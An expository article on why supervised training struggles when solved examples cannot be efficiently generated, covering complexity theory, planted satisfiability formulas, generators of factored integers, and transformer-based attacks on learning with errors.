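# Limits of supervised training when solved examples cannot be efficiently generated

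## Search problems, verifiers and solved examples

Supervised training is the standard way to teach a machine-learning model a task. People collect many problems with their correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. If training goes well, the model also answers new problems of the same kind correctly. This method requires someone to supply the answers. People can do this for photographs of cats and dogs, though the work is tedious. For some other tasks, anyone can check an answer but nobody knows how to find one, so nobody can supply the answers for a training set.

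Solved examples are harder to generate for some tasks than for others. Nobody knows a fast way to factor an arbitrary 600-digit number, but anyone can multiply two 300-digit primes to get a number of about 600 digits whose factors they already know. For other tasks, people can generate only unusual solved problems, and for some, nobody knows how to generate any efficiently. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take.

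### Instances, solutions and verifiers

In a search problem, one is given an instance x and must find a solution y that satisfies a fixed rule. In factoring, for example, 391 is an instance and the pair (17, 23) is a solution. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether a solution satisfies the rule. Here it multiplies 17 by 23 and compares the product with 391. A solved example is an instance paired with a correct solution.

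A procedure is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about n² steps. Trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number up to its square root takes about 10^(n/2) steps, which exceeds any fixed power of n once n is large enough. *One-Way Functions vs. TFNP* (Folwarczný, Göös and colleagues, 2023) defines a search problem by any polynomial-time verifier V. The task is to find, for each x, a y of at most polynomial length with V(x, y) = 1.

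The decision version of a search problem asks only whether a solution exists. Complexity theorists sort decision problems into classes:

- P contains those that an efficient algorithm can answer, such as whether a road map connects two towns.
- NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient verifier can check. "Can some choice of true and false for the variables make this logical formula true?" is in NP, because the choice itself is the certificate.
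- coNP is the mirror image, with a certificate for every "no". "Is this formula false whatever values its variables take?" is in coNP, because a single satisfying assignment proves the "no".
- The intersection of NP and coNP has certificates both ways. "Does n have a prime factor below k?" belongs there, since the full prime factorization of n settles the matter in either direction.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP; satisfiability, the formula problem above, is the usual example. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP, but neither has been proved, so calling a problem in NP hard relies on an unproved assumption. On November 23, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for it since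 the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Five days later, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved.

For satisfiability, deciding whether a formula has a solution is about as hard as finding one. Given a satisfiable formula, someone with a fast decision procedure can set the first variable to true, check whether the formula still has a solution, switch the variable to false if it doesn't, and move on to the next variable. This finds a solution after about n checks, where n is the number of variables. The two problems differ more as sources of training data, because a verifier can check a solution but can't check a "no" label that comes without a proof.

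In a total search problem every instance has a solution, so the decision version is trivial and only the search can be hard. For example, a program that maps strings of n bits to strings of n − 1 bits has more inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output, and the task is to find such a pair. TFNP is the class of total search problems with efficient verifiers. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that totality here involves no promise. Finding a satisfying assignment for a formula that is promised to have one depends on that promise being true, while counting alone guarantees that the colliding pair exists. Total problems are also unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP would then equal coNP, as Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) recall in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*. Evidence that they are hard therefore has to come from other sources, mostly cryptography.

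### Hard on typical instances

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, which a trained model may never be given. The model needs to work on instances drawn from its target distribution. A problem is hard on average for a stated distribution if no efficient algorithm solves more than a small fraction of the instances drawn from it. Satisfiability for random formulas with a suitable number of clauses is a popular candidate, though Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) note in *Average-Case Complexity* that no hardness result supports the belief that it is hard on average.

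The threshold for calling a problem hard on average is partly a convention. Fleming and colleagues call a problem hard on average if some efficient sampler outputs instances that no polynomial-time algorithm solves with probability 2/3. Cryptographers need a much stronger condition. Bogdanov and Trevisan retell Adi Shamir's 1979 argument that a cipher is worthless if an attacker can break two thirds of its keys very quickly, even if the remaining third take so long that the average attack time is enormous.

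A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs. Strictly, any efficient algorithm must recover an input with only vanishing probability, smaller than one over any polynomial. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two random primes of equal length. One-way functions matter for making training data because picking an input and computing its output produces a hard instance along with its solution. If one-way functions exist, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan stress that nobody knows how to prove the converse of either implication, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself establish that any problem is hard on typical instances.

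### What a generator has to deliver

Supervised training needs many correct labels, on instances that match the target distribution. People tend to overlook the need for matching instances. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, were trained on simple reasoning problems. They answered new questions from the training distribution perfectly, but fell to chance level on another distribution that wasn't chosen to be adversarial. The networks had the capacity to represent a correct solution, but had learned something else that happened to work on the training distribution.

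A generator is an efficient randomized procedure that outputs solved examples. Producing some solved examples is easy. For example, a program can print powers of two with their correct factorizations indefinitely, but these examples don't show how to factor 391.

A complete generator gives every instance a non-zero probability. That sounds demanding, but for a total search problem it is almost free. Pick x at random, pick y at random, and run the verifier. If it accepts, output the pair; if not, output some stock example. Every instance now has a positive chance of appearing with a correct solution, and in practice the program prints the stock example until the end of time. (For a problem that is not total, the trick covers only the instances that have solutions. An instance without one leaves the verifier nothing to accept.)

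A representative generator is the useful kind: its instances follow almost exactly the target distribution. "Almost exactly" refers to total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, Mark Jerrum's textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* defines it as

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

and this equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of instances. Take that set to be the instances a model solves. The model's success rates under P and under Q can then differ by at most d(P, Q), and for some models they differ by exactly that much.

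*Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* (2014) observes that the distance between the uniform distribution over all formulas and the uniform distribution over satisfiable formulas is exactly the share of formulas that have no solution. This distance is near zero when formulas have few clauses, because almost all of them are satisfiable, and it approaches one as the number of clauses grows and almost none are.

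A useful condition between complete and representative is that the target distribution never gives an instance more than c times the probability that the generator gives it. A model's failure rate on the target is then at most c times its failure rate on the generator's output. Bogdanov and Trevisan use this relation, called domination, to carry algorithms from one distribution to another. A modest c is tolerable if training makes the error low enough, but for the stock-example generator c is exponentially large, so the bound is useless.

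### Planting and the number of solutions

Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions*, compare two ways to produce a solved example for satisfiability. The first is to draw a random formula and then pick one of its satisfying assignments at random, which gives the right instances but requires a solver. The second is to draw a random assignment and then build a random formula from clauses that the assignment satisfies. Choosing the solution first and then building an instance that it solves is called planting, and it requires no solver.

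Write N(x) for the number of solutions of instance x, and suppose that planting amounts to drawing a pair (x, y) uniformly from all correct pairs. The number of correct pairs is the sum of N(x′) over all instances x′, and exactly N(x) of them contain x. So

Pr[x] = N(x) / Σ N(x′).

An instance appears in proportion to how many solutions it has.

The supposition holds for satisfiability by symmetry. Each clause of three literals (variables or their negations) rules out one of the eight ways to set its variables. Every assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of all possible clauses, so all assignments satisfy the same number of formulas. Choosing an assignment uniformly, and then choosing clauses uniformly from those it satisfies, thus draws uniformly from all pairs of a formula and a satisfying assignment. When some solutions solve more instances than others, the weight formula needs a correction.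 Each solution y of x then adds 1/M(y) to the weight of x instead of 1, where M(y) is the number of instances that y solves.

A toy problem with three instances shows the size of the effect. Let the target distribution be uniform.

| Instance | Solutions N(x) | Probability under planting | Target probability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
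| C | 8 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.467 |

The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences, or about 0.47. A model that learns to solve only C scores 80% on planted data and 33% on the target, a gap equal to that distance. The generator is complete because every instance has a solution and therefore a positive weight, but it is far from representative. The domination factor c is 0.333/0.1, or about 3.3. In general, for a uniform target, c is the average number of solutions per instance divided by the smallest number. That ratio can be exponential when typical instances have a great many solutions and a few have only one.

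Feige, Flaxman and Vilenchik (2009), in *On the diameter of the set of satisfying assignments*, prove that a planted formula has on average at least as many solutions as a uniformly drawn satisfiable one. In the toy problem, the average is 6.6 for planted instances and 3.3 for uniformly drawn solvable ones. The averages are equal only if all solvable instances have the same number of solutions, in which case planting introduces no bias.

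The obvious fix is rejection sampling, which plants a pair, keeps it with probability 1/N(x), and otherwise discards it. Each instance then has weight N(x) · 1/N(x) = 1. In the toy problem, A, B and C are each drawn and kept with probability 0.1, so three draws in ten are usable. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) uses the same weights in a proof, where summing 1/N(x) over all correct pairs gives the number of satisfiable formulas.

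The weights are easy to write down, but a program that uses them has to compute N(x), and Jerrum's chapter remarks that exact counting is rarely possible in polynomial time.

Knowing one solution does not, in general, make it easier to count the solutions. Folwarczný and colleagues, for a different purpose, alter an arbitrary circuit so that it also accepts the all-ones input. The altered circuit then has a known solution, but it has a second one only if the original circuit had a solution other than all ones, and deciding that is as hard as satisfiability. With extra input bits that multiply the original solutions, even a rough count is enough to decide whether such a solution exists.

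Solutions to some problems can be sampled efficiently. In *Relationship between Counting and Sampling*, Vigoda (2006) samples matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoint, and uses a rejection step to correct a slight bias in the sampler. The step requires the total number of matchings, which is unknown, but an efficient approximate counter estimates it closely enough that more than half of the runs still succeed.

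### Where the pairs can come from

Besides planting, one can generate solved examples by running a solver on instances from the target distribution. If the solver always succeeds, the pairs are representative. If it succeeds on only 70% of instances, the pairs lie at distance 0.30 from the target, by the same calculation as for satisfiable formulas, and the missing 30% are likely to be the instances people wanted a model to solve. If a solver is fast on every instance, there is little reason to train a model, so in practice this method uses slow solvers on small instances.

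One can also enlarge a small set of solved examples by transforming them. Renaming the n variables of a solved formula, and swapping some of them with their negations, can produce up to 2^n · n! formulas, and applying the same changes to the known solution solves each new formula. These formulas add little variety, however, because they all have the same structure and the same number of solutions as the original.

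Training on a verifier doesn't require solved examples prepared in advance. The trainer draws instances from the target distribution, the model attempts them, and the trainer keeps or rewards whatever the verifier accepts. The accepted solutions are correct, but the model has to succeed sometimes. If an attempt at x succeeds with probability p(x), the first accepted solution takes about 1/p(x) attempts. With a fixed number of attempts per instance, x appears among the accepted pairs in proportion to its target probability times p(x). For a model that guesses uniformly at random, p(x) is the number of correct answers, N(x), divided by the number of possible answers. If the target distribution is also uniform, the accepted pairs follow exactly the planted distribution, which planting would have produced without exponentially many attempts.

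## Factoring integers, where solved examples are easy to make

Every integer above 1 has exactly one factorization into primes, apart from the order of the factors. Factoring is therefore a total search problem with one solution per instance. Besides multiplying the proposed factors, the verifier has to test each of them for primality, which also takes polynomial time. Finding the factors seems to be much harder. A large quantum computer could do it quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but on ordinary computers the fastest public method is the number field sieve. Its running time for a number N is roughly

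exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which grows much more slowly than the time for trial division but still outgrows every polynomial in the number of digits. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, depends on this difficulty. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who factors that product can compute the private key.

### Two ways to make factored numbers

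The cryptographic distribution is the easier one to sample. To make a 2,048-bit example, a program draws random 1,024-bit numbers until it has two primes, then multiplies them. About one number in 710 of that size is prime, so the search is short. Software that creates RSA keys does essentially the same thing, so the examples are representative of RSA keys.

Suppose the target is instead a uniformly random integer between 1 and n. Drawing the integer first leaves the program with a number it can't factor, and multiplying randomly chosen primes produces some integers far too often. Bach (1988), in *How to Generate Factored Random Numbers*, solved this problem with an algorithm that draws a factored integer uniformly from the range between N/2 and N, using on the order of log N primality tests. Kalai (2003), in *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily*, found a slower but much simpler method:

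1. Draw a number uniformly from 1 to n, then another uniformly from 1 to the number just drawn, and so on until the draw is 1.
2. Multiply the primes in this sequence, counting repeats, to get r. (If there are none, r is 1.)
3. If r exceeds n, start again.
4. Otherwise output r and its primes with probability r/n, and start again if this random choice fails.

When n = 20, the draws 14, 7, 3, 1 include the primes 7 and 3, so r = 21, which is greater than n, and the program starts again. The draws 18, 5, 2, 2, 1 include the primes 5, 2 and 2, so r = 20, which the program keeps with probability 20/20. The draws 11, 6, 4, 1 include only the prime 11, so r = 11, which the program keeps with probability 11/20.

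The proof that the output is uniform starts with how often a given number j appears in the sequence. The first draw that is at most j is equally likely to be any number from 1 to j, so it equals j with probability 1/j. If it does, the next draw is again uniform from 1 to j. Therefore j appears exactly a times with probability (1/j)^a · (1 − 1/j). The first draw below j is uniform from 1 to j − 1 no matter how often j appeared, so the counts for different numbers are independent.

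Now take a number r in which each prime p appears a_p times. Multiplying the probabilities over all primes up to n gives

Pr[r] = Π (1/p)^(a_p) · (1 − 1/p) = C/r, where C = Π (1 − 1/p).

C is the same for every r. Step 4 multiplies this probability by r/n, so a single run outputs each integer from 1 to n with probability C/n. This is rejection sampling again, but the program only needs r, which it has just built, and doesn't have to count solutions.

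A run succeeds with probability n · C/n = C. For n = 20, C is about 0.171, so the program needs 5.8 runs on average, or 4.8 restarts. For large n, a theorem of Franz Mertens implies that the expected number of runs is about 1.78 · ln n, or roughly 2,500 for 2,048-bit numbers. *Generating Random Factored Gaussian Integers, Easily* reports that r stays within the bound in about 56% of runs (the limit is e^(−γ), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant), so step 4 causes slightly more than half of the restarts. Each run tests about ln n numbers for primality, for a total of about 3.6 million tests at 2,048 bits, which is a lot of work for one training example but still polynomial.

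Solved examples can be generated from other distributions too. Bach and Sorenson's *Algorithms to Generate Factored Smooth Integers* shows how to generate integers whose prime factors all lie below a chosen limit. One of its algorithms counts these integers exactly, then outputs the one at a random position in the list.

The choice of generator matters because uniform integers and RSA numbers pose different problems. Trial division up to one million, then a primality test on what remains, completely factors about 1.7% of random 2,048-bit integers but no RSA numbers of that size. Only about one 2,048-bit integer in 3.3 million is a product of two 1,024-bit primes, so a model could solve all but that fraction of uniform instances and still fail on every RSA key. But this domination factor of 3.3 million is modest by the standards of complexity theory, because it grows only as the square of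 the number of bits. A model whose failure rate on uniform integers was far below one in 3.3 million would have to factor most RSA numbers.

### Discrete logarithms

Solved examples are even easier to make for the discrete logarithm problem. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers modulo p run through all the values from 1 to p − 1. Given one of these values, h, the task is to find the exponent x with g^x = h modulo p. A solved example can be made by drawing x uniformly from 0 to p − 2 and computing h by repeated squaring. Each h has exactly one exponent in this range, so planting a uniform x gives an exactly uniform h, with no correction or restart needed. For instance, with p = 11 and g = 2, the exponents 0 to 9 give 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, each value once.

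A model that solves only a small fraction of discrete logarithm instances can be used to solve any of them. To find the exponent of a particular h, we can pick a random k and give the model h · g^k, which is a uniformly random instance. If the model correctly outputs x′, then the exponent of h is x′ − k (modulo p − 1), which we can check with a single exponentiation. A model that solved just 1% of uniform instances would therefore solve any chosen instance after about 100 attempts. Nobody knows a similar method for factoring, so a model that factored 1% of RSA numbers would break only about 1% of keys.

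### Why unlimited pairs do not help

Anyone can run these generators, including an attacker. Suppose a polynomial amount of training on the generated pairs produced a network that factored a useful share of RSA numbers. The generator, the training procedure and the trained network would together be an efficient factoring algorithm, and RSA would be broken. So if factoring RSA numbers is hard on average, no polynomial amount of training on these pairs can produce such a network, whatever its architecture. The same argument applies to any one-way function, and hard problems can be efficiently generated together with their solutions exactly when one-way functions exist.

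The solved examples contain enough information to learn a correct factoring method. Trial division takes a few lines of code and agrees with every correct pair, so a learner with unlimited time could find it by trying all short programs. But trial division is too slow, so a useful network would have to run a much faster method within its limited computation. Training would have to discover that method, and the correct answers may contain no hint of it. Representative pairs are therefore necessary for supervised training but not sufficient.

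Experiments on modular arithmetic show that training can fail even when a fast method exists. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena et al., 2026) describes a 2024 result by François Charton and Julia Kempe on multiplication modulo 67, a calculation a schoolchild can do. Transformers usually can't learn it from a large set of examples that each appear once, but they reach 100% accuracy when trained on a smaller set with repeats.

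### Neural attacks on learning with errors

The most sustained attempt to break cryptography by training networks concerns learning with errors, or LWE, the basis of several systems meant to resist quantum computers. A secret is a list s of n integers. Each public pair consists of a random list a and the number

b = a · s + e modulo q,

where a · s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and e is a small random error. With q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (5, 9, 14), the sum is 19, which leaves 2 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes b = 3. The attacker sees many pairs and must find s. Without the errors, schoolbook elimination would do.

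One could choose secrets, generate LWE instances from them, and train a network to map whole instances to their secrets. SALSA, which Emily Wenger, Charton, Kristin Lauter and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a new transformer for each secret s, with a as the input and b as the label. Learning to predict b means learning s. To recover a secret of zeros and ones from the trained network, the attacker adds q/2 to one entry of a. The correct b then shifts by q/2 if the matching entry of s is 1, and changes only through the error if it is 0. The attacker can tell which from the network's predictions once they are somewhat better than chance.

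The first version trained on 2 million pairs and recovered secrets with three ones among at most 128 entries. There are only 341,376 such secrets of length 128, so trying them all would have been easier, as Alfarano and colleagues acknowledge. The attack also needed millions of intercepted pairs with the same secret, which no realistic attacker would have.

A 2023 successor, PICANTE, needed only 4n intercepted pairs. It combined them in many ways and applied lattice reduction, a classical technique that makes the entries of a smaller but the errors larger. This produced 4 million training pairs, from which a transformer recovered secrets with 31 ones among 256 entries and 60 ones among 350. PICANTE also read secret bits directly from the transformer's attention weights, as *NoMod* (2025) describes. The next version, VERDE, reached 63 ones among 512 entries. It also explained that the network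 struggles when a · s exceeds q and wraps around, which lattice reduction makes less frequent by shrinking the entries of a. A later version, FRESCA, extended the attack to 1,024 entries.

Much of this progress came from the classical step. Reduction shrinks the later entries of a but leaves the first ones almost as large, and researchers call the secret bits that multiply these large entries "cruel". Once an attacker knows the cruel bits, the rest are easy to find. Until 2026 the neural attacks recovered only secrets with at most three ones among the cruel bits. Cool and Cruel, a non-neural attack, tries the possible values of those bits and does well in small dimensions. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of public LWE datasets, includes both kinds of attack as baselines.

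Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit from three cruel ones to eight by using more data and repeating it. Their transformer has four layers and trains for about five days on one graphics processor, seeing at most 2 billion examples, repeats included. They spent about 42 million processor hours on lattice reduction to make their datasets. In one experiment, with 256 entries and q near 2^20, they took four secrets with four cruel ones each and trained 16 networks per secret, counting a secret as recovered if any of the 16 found all its cruel bits:

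| Different pairs | Each seen once | Twice | 5 times | 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 100 million | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 200 million | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 400 million | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | not run |

Adding one more cruel 1 to the secret made the task much harder, and no combination recovered more than one secret in four. Repetition helped, but using more distinct pairs worked at least as well for the same total number of examples seen. In a smaller test without lattice reduction, showing fewer pairs more times worked better. Four million pairs shown ten times were enough to find a secret with five 1s when there was no noise, while 20 million pairs shown twice were not.

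The neural attack recovered secrets with up to 75 ones among 512 entries when q was near 2^41, compared with 60 for Cool and Cruel. Brute force would need about 10^91 attempts to find such a secret, far too many for the attack to have succeeded by guessing. But a smaller q makes the problem much harder. With q near 2^28, both attacks recovered at most 12 ones among 512 entries. ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum encryption, uses a structured variant of LWE with q = 3,329, or about 2^12. At its lowest security level, a secret has 512 entries, of which about 350 are non-zero on average, far more than the neural attacks have recovered even with a much larger q.

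### The public record in late 2026

The best public attacks on factoring use the number field sieve, not networks trained on factored numbers. In 2020 a computation of roughly 2,700 core-years factored the 250-digit challenge number RSA-250, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). That record stood until September 2026, when a team at the company Cognition factored RSA-260 in about three weeks with its coding system Devin, using roughly $400,000 of computing time. On September 19, Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both primes, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication.

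*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) points out that AI contributed engineering to these records, moving the software to graphics processors and managing the runs, but the algorithm stayed the same. The paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million. Standard 2,048-bit keys are much further from being factored, since the running-time formula implies that they require about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

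Some of the AI results that followed were mathematical. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and forge signatures made with them, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). Later that month, Google published AI-generated papers that prove the running time of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions. They contain no faster attack, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). Anthropic released four papers on lattices, which Martin summarized in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). One gives new quantum methods for attacking ML-KEM and a related signature standard but poses no immediate threat to either, and the other three support the security of such systems.

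There is now also a serious reason to doubt that factoring is hard. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the US post-quantum standards are unaffected and there is no immediate threat to the public. They published neither the methods nor the names of the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Elliptic-curve systems rely on a version of the discrete logarithm problem, so the weaknesses may concern both of the problems for which solved examples are easy to make. If they include a fast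 way to factor, Kalai's algorithm becomes unnecessary, because a program could draw a random integer and factor it directly.

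## Random satisfiability formulas, where planting changes the problem

Planting works perfectly for discrete logarithms because each value has exactly one exponent. But logical formulas vary enormously in their number of solutions, so planting changes how often each formula appears. The standard example is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each clause joins three literals with "or", as in (a or not b or c), and an assignment must make every clause true. A program draws a random formula with n variables and m clauses by picking each clause uniformly from all possible clauses. Each set of three variables allows eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations.

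The density m/n largely determines whether a formula has a solution. Almost all large random formulas below a threshold density have a solution, and almost none above it do. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) puts this threshold at 4.267 clauses per variable. Formulas near the threshold are the hardest for solvers, so researchers usually choose them as the target distribution.

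### The cost of labelling with a solver

The direct way to label a formula is to run a complete solver, which either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed a leading solver, CaDiCaL, on random formulas near the threshold. Producing one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula took 9 milliseconds at 100 variables, half a second at 200 and 4 seconds at 250. Their extrapolation implies about 28 hours at 500 variables and 300,000 years at 1,000.

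Most of this computing time goes to the unsatisfiable formulas. The solver has to rule out every assignment, and Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Arbitrarily Large Labelled Random Satisfiability Formulas for Machine Learning Training*, point out that proofs of unsatisfiability grow exponentially with the number of variables. Finding solutions is easier. The best local search in Skenderi and colleagues' benchmark solves typical large 3-SAT formulas up to a density of about 4.2. But when such a search fails, the failure doesn't show whether the formula has no solution or the search missed one.

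In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c above zero. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which gives the number N(x) needed for rejection sampling. But according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, it beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, so it can't label any formula that anyone could write down.

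Planting a hidden assignment is the obvious substitute, since it takes a fraction of a second even for very large formulas.

### A hint in every clause

For any three variables, planting excludes the one clause out of eight whose literals all disagree with the hidden assignment. The first literal agrees with the assignment in four of the remaining seven clauses. Each literal of a planted formula therefore has probability 4/7 of agreeing with the hidden assignment.

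At a density of 4.2, a variable occurs 3 × 4.2 = 12.6 times on average, with 7.2 occurrences that agree and 5.4 that disagree. The expected surplus is 1.8, and its standard deviation is √12.6, or about 3.5. A majority vote sets each variable to true if it appears more often without negation than with it, and otherwise to false. At this density the vote recovers about 69% of the hidden values, compared with 50% for guessing. As the density rises, the surplus grows in proportion to it but the standard deviation grows only as its square root, so the vote improves:

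| Clauses per variable | Expected surplus | Standard deviation | Hidden values recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 87% |
| 50 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 96% |
| 100 | 42.9 | 17.3 | 99% |

Near the threshold, the vote alone doesn't solve the formula, but it helps guide a search toward a solution. WalkSAT, a simple local search, repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues found in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that WalkSAT's running time on planted formulas grew only as about n^1.58, even at the hardest density, and that it easily handled 10,000 variables. On natural formulas near the threshold, its running time grows exponentially.

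One can also detect planting without looking for a solution. The test squares the difference between each variable's unnegated and negated occurrences, then adds up the squares. For natural formulas with 1,000 variables and a density of 4.2, the sum averages 12,600, with a standard deviation of about 560. Planting adds 1.8² per variable, which raises the average to 15,840. A natural formula almost never reaches that value, and the gap widens with n, so the total variation distance between planted and natural formulas approaches one.

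### Formulas with too many solutions

Planting draws each formula in proportion to N(x), its number of solutions. Formulas have many solutions when each variable appears mostly negated or mostly unnegated. If a variable is mostly unnegated, for example, setting it to true satisfies many clauses and leaves fewer constraints on the other variables. Weighting by N(x) therefore predicts the same surplus as counting clauses.

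Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, calculate how many extra solutions to expect. Take an assignment that agrees with the hidden one on a share s of the variables. It violates exactly one of the eight clauses on any three variables, and planting has already excluded that clause if the two assignments agree on all three, which happens with probability s³. The assignment therefore satisfies a random planted clause with probability

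1 − (1 − s³)/7.

Raising this to the power m and multiplying by the number of assignments with that s gives the expected number of solutions at that distance. At a density of 4.2, a planted formula has roughly e^(0.20n) solutions on average, and most of them agree with the hidden one on about 75% of the variables. Natural formulas have 2^n · (7/8)^(4.2n) solutions on average, or about e^(0.13n). With 1,000 variables, a planted formula has on average more than 10^29 times as many solutions as a natural one.

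Even among natural formulas, rare ones with a huge number of solutions account for most of the average number of solutions. At density 5 and 10,000 variables, a random formula has about 10^110 solutions on average, but a bound that Achlioptas, Daswaney and Papakonstantinou use implies that fewer than one in 10^150 of these formulas has any solution.

*Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* cites proofs by Coja-Oghlan, Michael Krivelevich and Dan Vilenchik that far above the threshold, planted formulas again match random formulas that happen to be satisfiable. But at such densities a majority vote recovers nearly all of the hidden assignment, so these formulas are easy to solve.

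### Quiet planting

Some problems allow planting that leaves almost no trace. In graph colouring, each point of a graph must get one of q colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. To plant a solution, a program colours the points at random, then adds random links between points of different colours. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that up to a critical density of links, these graphs have the same properties as random ones. They called this quiet planting. On graphs with 100,000 points and five colours, a local search made the same progress whether or not the graph had a planted solution.

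Quiet planting works here because the colours are interchangeable. Swapping two colours throughout a solution gives another solution, so the graph does not bias any point towards a particular colour. The number of solutions also varies much less between graphs. *Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* proves that, for almost all random graphs in the relevant range, ln N(x) divided by the number of points is close to the same constant. It compares planting to digging a crater in a landscape that already has exponentially many, so one more makes little difference.

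This theorem is weaker than full equivalence. N(x) can still vary by factors that grow more slowly than an exponential, so the proof transfers a property from planted to random graphs only if its failure under planting is extremely unlikely. Krzakala and Zdeborová's stronger claim comes from statistical physics, and they note that the rigorous proof does not reach the critical density. For three colours, the proof covers graphs with an average of up to 3.83 links per point, while random graphs remain colourable up to about 4.69.

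Quiet planting also works for two-colouring hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two points. Krzakala and Zdeborová give random satisfiability as an example where their results don't apply, because a variable that appears mostly without negation has a preferred value. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan prove that the solution counts of random formulas don't cluster around their average as those of colourings do. The discrepancy shrinks exponentially as clauses get longer, so it is especially large for 3-SAT, whose clauses are short.

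### Balancing the clauses

One can remove the pull by choosing some clauses less often than others. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, use a number q below 1 and keep a clause with probability q^t, where t is how many of its literals agree with the hidden assignment. The average of t is then

3(1 + 2q + q²) / (3 + 3q + q²).

Setting this to 3/2, so that half of all literals agree, gives q² + q = 1 and q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, the majority vote points away from the hidden assignment.

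Barthel and colleagues studied balanced formulas with different shares of clauses in which all three literals agree. WalkSAT needed exponential time when this share was between 7.7% and 25%. At exactly 25%, the formulas can be treated as systems of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. Choosing q = 0.618 gives a share of 7.3%, just below the hard range.

When the share is zero, the opposite of the hidden assignment is also a solution. Barthel and colleagues found that WalkSAT's running time on these formulas grew only as n^2.3. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, who proposed the same construction, tested WalkSAT and three other solvers and judged the formulas about as hard as natural ones.

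Hard formulas aren't necessarily representative. With 100 variables and a density of 4.2, fewer than one natural formula in 10^22 has two opposite solutions. A generator that always hides such a pair can't produce satisfiable formulas that lack one. The other balanced mixtures below 25% can produce every satisfiable formula, but not necessarily in the right proportions. A later paper, *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012), studies quiet planting for satisfiability itself.

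### Training networks on generated formulas

Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced the best-known neural approach, NeuroSAT, in 2019. It treats a formula as a network of literals and clauses that exchange messages, and it learns from one label per formula, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Its training formulas came in pairs that differed in one clause. A program made each pair by adding random clauses and running a solver after each one. The repeated solving kept the formulas small, at 40 to 200 variables.

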